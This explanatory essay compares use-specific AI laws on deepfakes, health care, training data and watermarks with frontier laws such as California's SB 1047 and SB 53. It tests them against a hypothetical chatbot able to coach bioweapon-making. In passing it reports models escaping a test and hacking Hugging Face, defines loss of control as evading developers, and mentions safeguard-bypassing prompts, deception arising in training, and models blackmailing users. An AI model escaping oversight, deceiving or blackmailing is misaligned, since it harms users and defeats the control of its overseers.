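# Piecemeal AI laws and comprehensive frontier regulation: which can constrain catastrophic risk?

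## Use-specific laws, frontier laws and five questions to ask of either

Laws on artificial intelligence fall roughly into two groups. A use-specific law applies to one use, sector or kind of output of AI, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes or a rule that clinics must tell patients when AI wrote a message to them. A frontier law applies to the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It covers them because of what the models could do, regardless of how anyone is using them. Most AI statutes are use-specific. People disagree about whether these statutes can also guard against a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and the dispute reached a decisive point in California in September 2024.

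### The veto of September 2024

On 29 September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and similarly grave harms. Newsom had meanwhile been signing narrower AI bills. The Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), counted 17 in 30 days, although the same release lists 18. MultiState, in *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, also counted 18.

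Four of the 18 deal with sexual imagery, including AI-generated child abuse material. Three deal with election advertising and deceptive election content, two with digital replicas of performers and of the dead, two with health care, and two with schools. Two more require developers to disclose what data they trained on and which content their systems produced. One clarifies a privacy statute, and one gives California law a uniform definition of AI. The last, SB 896, is the only one that touches on catastrophe. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services, rather than the companies that build the models, to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, and the governor's office mentioned mass-casualty events among those threats.

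In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them. He argued that regulating only the biggest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He still accepted the need for early action, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

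Wiener retorted that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That is a little unfair, because both complaints can be true. If size is a poor stand-in for danger, a size threshold will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless uses. Wiener made a stronger point in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, where he pointed out that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the question was whether to let large models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

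The 18 signed bills do not resolve that question. A developer could publish its training-data summary, mark its synthetic images and comply with everything else in the package, and still release a model able to give someone step-by-step help in making a nerve agent. So the charge of false security also applies to a long list of AI laws, which can reassure the public even if none of them limits a dangerous capability.

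Newsom has since moved somewhat closer to Wiener's position. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a frontier law that California State Assembly staff described as "much narrower than its predecessor". In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, he asked for advice on several additions to that law, including a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. By the start of December he was planning another order, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*.

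### One model, many uses

The dispute over what to regulate is easier to follow if you know how these models work. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input (a question, a photograph, a file of code) into an output (an answer, an image, a series of commands to a computer). Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the patterns in an enormous body of text, code and images. The model learns both French and chemistry from this data, without anyone programming them in separately. Further training makes it better at following instructions and completing tasks.

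The result is a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. SB 53 uses the term "foundation model" and sets a three-part test for it, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each law sets that threshold differently.

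The model that the developer Anthropic released in November 2026 has a wide range of uses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists some of what it did during prerelease testing: it helped engineers through large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Customers use the same weights in thousands of other ways, from answering complaints to reviewing contracts, and Anthropic does not choose each use. It also cannot easily keep the good uses of a skill and remove the bad ones. Knowledge of how a virus spreads helps a vaccine laboratory, but it would also help someone trying to cause an outbreak.

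A developer can put safeguards around a model's skills without removing them. Anthropic, for example, offers one model, with the same underlying capability, under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. A law about medical chatbots covers one product built on such a model but does not change the model's weights, which is why supporters of frontier laws want duties that start with the developer.

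Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which developers a frontier law covers. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which people often confuse with operations per second, a measure of speed. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds at full capacity, or between 11 and 12 days, to reach the threshold. Real machines run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

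Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. But it is only a proxy for risk. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The point at which a law starts to apply to a model matters as much as the law's threshold, because a model can do harm well before the public can use it. Developers, and sometimes outsiders, test what a model can do during or after training. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments, often begins around the same time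 as testing, before any public release and sometimes without one. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a model internally for months without having "deployed" it, though the law has separate provisions for internal use.

Release takes two forms. Most leading developers sell access over the internet and keep the weights, so they can add a safeguard later or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The last stage is use by others, where most use-specific laws apply.

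### Three routes to catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of the ways the law lists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, found much the same list across the American frontier bills. All of them include help with weapons and autonomous crime or cyberattack, and most include loss of control.

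The first risk is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one.

The next route is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. According to CSIS, an earlier Mythos model, released to a restricted group in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. The oversight condition narrows this route, because it may well exclude a gang that directs an attack step by step with a model's help. SB 1047, by contrast, expressly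 included a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

The last route is loss of control, which SB 53 describes as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 1047 did not list evasion of control as a separate harm, but it made a model's autonomous behaviour, or the escape of its weights, a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of one of the bill's listed harms.

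### The five questions

A statute's title is a poor guide to whether it would hinder any of this. These questions are a better one:

1. Whom does the law bind?
2. At what moment does it apply?
3. What does it require them to do?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

Two laws unrelated to AI serve as examples. A law against poisoning binds everybody. It applies when someone poisons another person or tries to, and it requires only that people refrain from doing so. The police investigate, usually after a death or a complaint, and the culprit goes to prison. A drug-approval law binds manufacturers. It applies before the first sale, and it requires them to run trials and submit the results. Officials with scientific training review the data, and a company that sells without approval faces penalties even if no patient is harmed.

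Both laws deal with dangerous substances, but neither can replace the other. The threat of prison may deter a murderer, but it won't reveal the flaw in a tablet that an honest company is about to sell to a million people. Drug approval doesn't stop someone from poisoning a person with weedkiller. It also requires the makers of safe drugs to pay for trials, and patients wait longer for those drugs. The case for accepting these burdens is strongest where the harm would be very large or irreversible, because no later punishment or compensation makes up for it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far frontier AI fits that description.

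SB 1047 is a good bill to try the questions on because it was detailed. The provisions below come from the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

The bill applied to developers of "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also applied to companies that trained a covered model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the compute thresholds with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models, but the dollar minimums would have changed only with inflation. A model trained for less than the minimum would therefore have remained outside the bill however dangerous it was, and Newsom's objection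 was sound on this point.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown" and adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. The shutdown had to cover the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. These duties therefore also applied to internal deployment.

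Unlike a disclosure law, SB 1047 also barred a developer from releasing or using a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

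The bill would have let developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, without the official approval that a new drug needs. Others could have examined that decision afterwards. From 2026, an outside auditor would have reviewed compliance every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and employees who took concerns to the state would have been protected against retaliation.

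The attorney general could have sued over a violation. If it caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million. A company able to spend $100 million on one training run could probably absorb either. It would have worried more about an injunction, because a court could have kept the model off the market. The attorney general could have sought an injunction for any violation, without first showing that anyone had been harmed.

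## Reading the laws on deepfakes, health care, training data and watermarks

Narrow AI laws have multiplied since the veto of SB 1047. American states enacted 150 AI-related laws in 2025, according to a Stanford report cited in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin. In June 2026, state legislatures had more than 1,500 AI bills pending. Someone checking whether the law already deals with AI will probably find a statute on deepfakes or watermarks long before a frontier law. These statutes are precise enough that the five questions have definite answers, and the EU and China also have rules on some of the same subjects.

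### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person, made or altered with software. The main U.S. federal law on sexual deepfakes is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), in force since 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without that person's consent, if the publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to. The forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18, and threats to publish carry somewhat shorter terms.

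The Act also applies to websites and apps that mainly host content from their users. When a victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image, and it must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had a year to set up a system for this. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, has enforced the duty since 19 May 2026. The Act applies only once somebody has published an image or is threatening to publish it. The company that built the image generator has no duties under the Act unless it also publishes the images or runs such a platform.

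California tried to regulate political deepfakes in 2024, but most of the attempt failed in court. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. It also required a label on satire and let people sue over posts that broke the law. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video imitating Kamala Harris's voice with AI, sued minutes after Newsom signed the two bills.

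Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he granted Kohls and the other plaintiffs summary judgment against it, finding that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. He wrote that the risks of deepfakes "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). He also ruled against AB 2655, because Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs' answering brief of March 2026 defends the ruling on AB 2655, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of Kohls's lawyers, so the appeal appears to concern that law. A more modest rule, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements,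 remained law after the October 2024 ruling (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024).

Even in full force, these election laws would have bound people who post videos and the sites that carry them. For sexual deepfakes, the EU has now targeted the tools used to make them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual ones. The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

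A company breaks this ban if it markets a system intended for making such images. It can also break the ban with a system built for another purpose. That happens when the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden output a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and monitoring for abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. If people do get round them, the company must take corrective measures, though the recitals allow an open-source release to be considered in deciding what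 is reasonable. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make such images.

This ban is unusual for a use-specific law because it depends on what a system can do, and it can keep a system off the market before anyone has complained about a picture. Its structure is close to SB 1047's bar on releasing unreasonably risky models. As a prohibited practice, a violation falls under the AI Act's highest tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. But the ban covers only one capability, and under the recitals it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" in question, so a developer may train and study such a system.

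### Health care

California's AB 3030 and SB 1120 have both been in force since January 2025. AB 3030 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a spoken message. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first, or if the message is about appointments or billing. The state's medical boards and health-facility regulators enforce the law with their usual disciplinary powers.

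Under SB 1120, health insurers may use software to help review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups, and the state's insurance regulators may inspect it. It also must not harm the patient "directly or indirectly", a broadly worded rule that applies only to the tools insurers use to review care.

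Illinois has gone further with HB 1806, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025. Goodwin describes it as an early benchmark for laws on AI in therapy. It prohibits AI from replacing licensed therapists and bars chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals. A therapist needs the patient's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, though not to schedule one. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban applies to anyone who offers therapy to the public in Illinois, so it can bind a technology company that markets a therapy chatbot, but it doesn't cover the same model in a homework helper.

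All of these laws make a licensed person responsible for a decision. That is sensible in a hospital, where such a person is already present and a board can take away their licence, but there is no such person when someone is alone at home with a general-purpose chatbot. A California law of September 2026 does require developers to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias in clinical decision tools (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), but it too applies to tools for one sector.

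### Training data

Laws on training data bind the companies that build models, so they might seem better suited to dealing with dangerous capabilities. California's AB 2013 applies to every generative AI system released since January 2022 and available to Californians, free or paid, according to the law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). It also covers companies that "substantially modify" someone else's system. There are few exemptions; one is for systems whose sole purpose is to ensure security and integrity.

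The developer has to post documentation on its website before each public release or substantial modification. The deadline for systems already on offer was 1 January 2026. The statute requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering 12 listed items. The developer must describe the types of data and their licensing status, say whether they contain personal information or synthetic data, and give the dates of collection (Goodwin, 2025). It must also describe how and why it cleaned or processed the data. The statute creates no inspector to review the documentation and sets no penalty of its own. Enforcement would probably have to come through California's general law on unfair competition.

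Article 53 of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a European Commission template. The template includes the names of the main datasets and, for material gathered from the web, the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. The duty also covers companies outside the EU that offer a model there, under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

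California's rule covers more companies, including makers of small and specialised systems, while the EU's rule has a standard form and an enforcer. Both disclosure rules are mainly meant to help copyright holders and people whose personal information ended up in a dataset. Neither restricts what a developer may train on, and neither applies until the model is made available to the public or put on the market.

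### Watermarks and labels

A developer can mark AI output by putting a visible label on a picture, attaching information to the file (metadata), or hiding a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes in pixel brightness. Metadata is easy to add, but it usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A hidden pattern lasts longer. Text is the hardest to mark well, because it offers less room for a pattern and paraphrasing can destroy the pattern.

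The first duties under California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942 in the 2024 package, took effect on 2 August 2026. Less than two months later, SB 1000 rewrote them with immediate effect. The original act covered providers with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer a visible label. SB 1000 removed both the threshold and the visible-label duty, according to the bill text and digest published by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organisation.

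The act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that the Californian public can use. It exempts some video-game products and, until 2029, systems that mainly assist people with disabilities. As far as is technically feasible, the provider must put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file that its system creates or significantly alters. The mark contains the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, and it must be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system. The act's definition of a generative AI system includes text generators, but the marking duty does not cover text.

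The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year-long violation would cost $1.825 million. A companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires large platforms to detect provenance data (information about a file's origin and later changes) and show it to users from 1 January 2027, and bars them from knowingly removing it. Requirements for camera and phone makers start in 2028.

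Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, users who publish deepfakes to label them, and AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's marking duty does cover text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has issued guidelines, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The chairs of the code's working group on marking credited California's act with an "instrumental role" in shaping it, in a statement included in Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

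China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content came into force on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the measures, which cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Online services generally have to add a visible or audible label wherever the content might mislead the public, and they must put a second label in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for the metadata and warn viewers when they find it or suspect that content is synthetic. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record of the request for at least six months.

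The Chinese rules also prohibit people from maliciously removing or forging labels and from supplying tools for doing so. California's act had no ban on distributing removal tools when it took effect (ComplexDiscovery, *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50*, 2026). The Chinese rules don't set their own fines, so authorities must rely on their powers under other laws to penalize violations. The rules require companies to include labelling material in the separate filings that some services must make before release.

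### Whom these laws bind, and when

| Law and starting date | Whom it binds | When its duties arise | Does any duty depend on what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025; platform duty May 2026) | People who publish or threaten to publish intimate images; platforms | At publication or threat; after a victim's request | No |
| California AB 2839 and AB 2655 (a federal court ruled against both in August 2025) | People who distribute election content; large platforms | Around an election | No |
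| EU nudification ban (December 2026) | Companies that supply AI systems; people who use them | At release and during use | Yes, but only on its ability to make sexual images |
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | When AI communicates with a patient | No |
| California SB 1120 (January 2025) | Health insurers | When they review treatment | No |
| Illinois HB 1806 (August 2025) | Therapists and anyone offering therapy | When they offer or provide it | No |
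| California AB 2013 (January 2026) | Developers of public generative AI systems | Before release or substantial modification | No |
| EU training-content summary (August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models | When the model reaches the market | Only in that the model must be general-purpose |
| California AI Transparency Act (August 2026; platforms January 2027) | Providers of public generative AI systems; large platforms | When a system produces media; when a platform distributes it | No |
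| EU Article 50 (August 2026) | Providers and users of AI systems | During a conversation; when content appears | No |
| China's labelling measures (September 2025) | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | When content appears or spreads | No |

The last column needs careful reading, because every definition of AI refers to some ability. California's transparency act, for example, covers systems that "can generate" synthetic content. That ability determines only whether the act covers a system. The provider of a covered system has the same duties whether or not the system can also plan an attack on a water supply. The nudification ban is the exception, because a system's legality can depend on how easily it produces a particular harmful output.

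### A chatbot that could help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that can coach someone with little scientific training through making a biological weapon about as well as an expert could. The chatbot has no safeguards against this use. It produces text and pictures, and anyone in California, Illinois, the EU or China can open an account.

The deepfake laws would require very little of the company. It doesn't publish intimate images or run a forum, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply to it. Even without the court rulings, California's election laws would apply only to people who post content and platforms that host it. The EU's nudification ban does apply, because the chatbot makes pictures, and the company would need effective safeguards against sexual images of real people and child abuse material. But it could fully comply with the ban without changing the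 chatbot's weapons advice.

In health care, AB 3030 and SB 1120 would bind a clinic or an insurer that bought access to the chatbot, but not the company that made it. HB 1806 would stop the company from offering the chatbot to people in Illinois as a therapist. A separate California law on companion chatbots comes closer to regulating the content of a conversation. According to Goodwin, it requires the operator to publish a safety protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If that law covered the chatbot, the protocol would apply when a user mentioned suicide but not when a user asked for help with a pathogen.

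Under AB 2013, the company would publish a web page, which might disclose that it trained the chatbot on scientific papers and public websites, roughly how much of each it used, and under what licences. A reader couldn't tell from this whether the chatbot gave good advice on weapons, since a model can acquire that skill by combining a lot of ordinary material. The statute defines training to include testing, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Biology questions that the company used to test the chatbot would therefore arguably belong in the summary, but the chatbot's score on them would not. The EU's summary would add the names of the websites that supplied the most text, but it wouldn't include the score either.

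The watermark rules would apply to some of the chatbot's output, but the novice would get the same instructions in California, the EU and China. In California the company would have to mark any picture or diagram, but not the written instructions. In the EU the chatbot would have to tell the user that it was an AI, and its text would carry a machine-readable mark. In China the text might need a visible label as well.

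So the company could comply with every law in the table and still offer the chatbot. Other rules would be bigger obstacles, including the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, China's pre-release filing and the American frontier laws. Anyone who followed the instructions would also be committing a very serious crime. It would be unfair to call the use-specific statutes failures on this evidence, because rules like the one about clinic emails were not meant to prevent epidemics.

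### Which contributions could matter in a catastrophe

Provenance marks, the most visible product of these laws, could reduce the confusion around a catastrophe but could do almost nothing to prevent one. Becker's office expects them to help voters and journalists judge what they see and to make impersonation scams harder. In an epidemic or a long blackout, officials could also check whether a video of a health minister giving false instructions came from a known AI system. But a missing mark wouldn't prove that the video was real, since an attacker could use a modified open-weight model that adds none. Marking videos also doesn't stop anyone from making a weapon or breaking into a power grid.

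Information about training data may be more relevant. Developers can make a model less useful to a would-be poisoner by removing the most dangerous scientific material before training. AB 2013 requires developers to describe how and why they cleaned their data, so a company that had removed such material would have to disclose this, at least in general terms. Outsiders could then compare companies and question those that reported no such removal. But the law doesn't require anyone to remove the material, and a vague sentence might well satisfy the disclosure requirement.

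The habit of compliance is harder to assess. A company that must document each release and mark its output needs to know which versions of its model are in circulation, and that knowledge would help in an emergency. California's transparency act contains a small recall procedure. When a provider discovers that an identifiable customer has modified a licensed system so that it no longer meets the marking rules, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send the customer a notice. A customer who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the customer does not, the provider must tell the attorney general.

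A safety law could use nearly the same procedure for customers who remove a safeguard against weapons advice, but it would have the same weaknesses. The act expressly says that a provider need not monitor or investigate its customers' modifications, and the procedure is useless against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model's weights.

The most valuable contribution of these laws may be regulatory staff, though some staff gain more relevant experience than others. The Commission's AI Office, which began enforcing the AI Act together with national authorities in August 2026, supervises both the training summaries and the most capable models. People who learn to question a developer about its data can use that experience when they question it about its safety tests. In California, the attorney general enforces both the watermark rules and SB 53. But disciplining clinics over missing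 notices gives medical boards no basis for judging whether a model could help make a nerve agent, and handling removal requests gives the Federal Trade Commission none either.

Lawmakers could reuse the drafting of the nudification ban. It shows that a statute can make the release of a general-purpose system depend on a dangerous capability and the quality of the safeguards, without any compute threshold. That would answer part of Newsom's complaint about size. But a ban that relied on a "reproducible outcome" would be much harder to enforce for advice on pathogens than for images. An inspector can type a request into an image generator and see within seconds whether the result is a forbidden picture. Finding out whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen would work takes rare expertise and perhaps a laboratory, and the inspector would have to keep the answer secret because it would be dangerous.

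Of the laws Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, AB 1864 is the most likely to hinder the chatbot's user. According to the Governor of California, it requires gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to follow safety guidelines, verify who their customers are and check what they are sending out. The law places no duty on the chatbot's maker, but it could stop a dangerous order whichever model had given the advice, even an open-weight one. It protects only against plans that need such an order, and a buyer may be able to find a supplier outside California's jurisdiction.

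## The case for regulating uses, and the older laws it relies on

A chatbot could give weapons advice while complying with every deepfake and watermark statute. Supporters of use-specific law respond that murder, terrorism and hacking are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. They argue that legislators should therefore add narrow rules where the older law has gaps, and otherwise leave developers alone. This argument combines a view about where new rules should apply with a factual claim about how much the older law can do. The two need separate examination, because new rules could be right to target uses even if the older law they rely on is too weak.

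### Harm happens in use

a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the case with a hammer. Someone who hurts a person with one answers for the injury, and lawmakers don't write a separate code for hammer-makers. Rules on how engineers build models, the firm argues, would burden small developers without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud. The firm invests in AI start-ups and so has money at stake, but for fraud the reasoning is sound. It is weaker for mass killing. A man with a hammer can hurt only a few people before the police arrive, and prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die.

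Jeremy Howard, a developer of open-source AI tools, argued in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced that the maker of a model can't guarantee harmless use any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can. If the law holds makers liable for harmful use, he argued, only big businesses with good lawyers will make such tools. This is a fair objection to a duty to prevent all harm, but SB 1047 would have required only reasonable care to prevent a short list of catastrophes, and only for models whose training had used more than $100 million of computation.

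Models also spread. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the provider of an open-weight model can't control what other people do with it. A rival can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. A law against poisoning applies to anyone who uses the copy to poison someone, while a duty on the original developer doesn't cover the copy at all. But before release, one known company normally holds the only set of weights, so a duty to test at that stage takes effect before most of the copying. After release, copies make use-based law harder to enforce too, because the police have to find an anonymous user who may live abroad.

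Restrictions on publishing models may also conflict with free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over the export of encryption programs, a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A law that forbids people to publish a model's weights, or requires them to get permission first, could face a constitutional challenge that a law against hacking would not. It is uncertain whether the argument extends to weights, since almost nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code. Use-specific laws can also violate the First Amendment, which Kohls used to defeat California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes. Duties to test a model or guard its weights restrict speech much less than a ban on publication, although compelled public reports can also raise free-speech questions.

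Others worry about the power of an office that must approve every model. It would decide what everybody else may use, and it could favour companies with friends in government. Large developers could also wait for a decision more easily than small ones. These are serious objections to licensing, but they have less force against duties to test, keep records and report, because those duties let the developer decide whether to release a model.

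### How wide a rule on uses can be

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in May 2024 that use-based law "often results in a far broader regulatory scope than technology-specific approaches", despite its reputation as the lighter option. His example was the EU's AI Act. A rule on frontier models applies to a handful of companies, while rules on uses can apply to every school, bank and employer that has bought AI.

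The policy writer Dean Ball quoted Hammond in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* and replied that Hammond had conflated rules on use with rules on conduct. A rule on use governs AI in a particular setting, such as a classroom. A rule on conduct forbids an act, such as fraud, whether or not the person used AI. Ball preferred rules on conduct, and illustrated the difference with the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A teacher may lawfully guess from a pupil's face that the pupil is sad. OpenAI had just demonstrated that GPT-4o could make the same guess through a phone's camera, and Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools. The ban would more plausibly apply to a school that used the model this way than to the model itself, but a headteacher would need legal advice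 to be sure, and that uncertainty is essentially Ball's objection to rules on use.

A commenter under the essay, who appears to be Hammond, agreed that rules on conduct are better than rules on use, but argued that they are still broader than a threshold that picks out a few frontier laboratories, and that they don't settle whether to have such a threshold. That seems right, since a country can forbid fraud and also supervise a handful of companies. Ball himself did not object to requiring the developers of the very largest models to report to the government.

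A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, supports Hammond's argument. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, read its definition of a decision as including the small choices that lead up to the final one. On that reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot. These assessments would have had nothing to do with pathogens or power grids. But the California and Illinois statutes on clinics and therapists are much narrower, so the Texas bill's breadth is a fault of its drafting as well as of regulating uses.

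### Flaws that users cannot repair

Supporters of regulating models argue that developers can address some dangers that the companies using their models cannot. Suppose someone discovers a prompt that makes a popular model ignore its safeguards. Thousands of companies have built products on that model, and most of them can neither retrain it nor tell that anything is wrong, but the developer can fix the flaw once for all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, are likely to arise during training, before there is any use to regulate. And if the risk is that a model will blackmail its users, it makes little sense to make those users responsible for preventing it.

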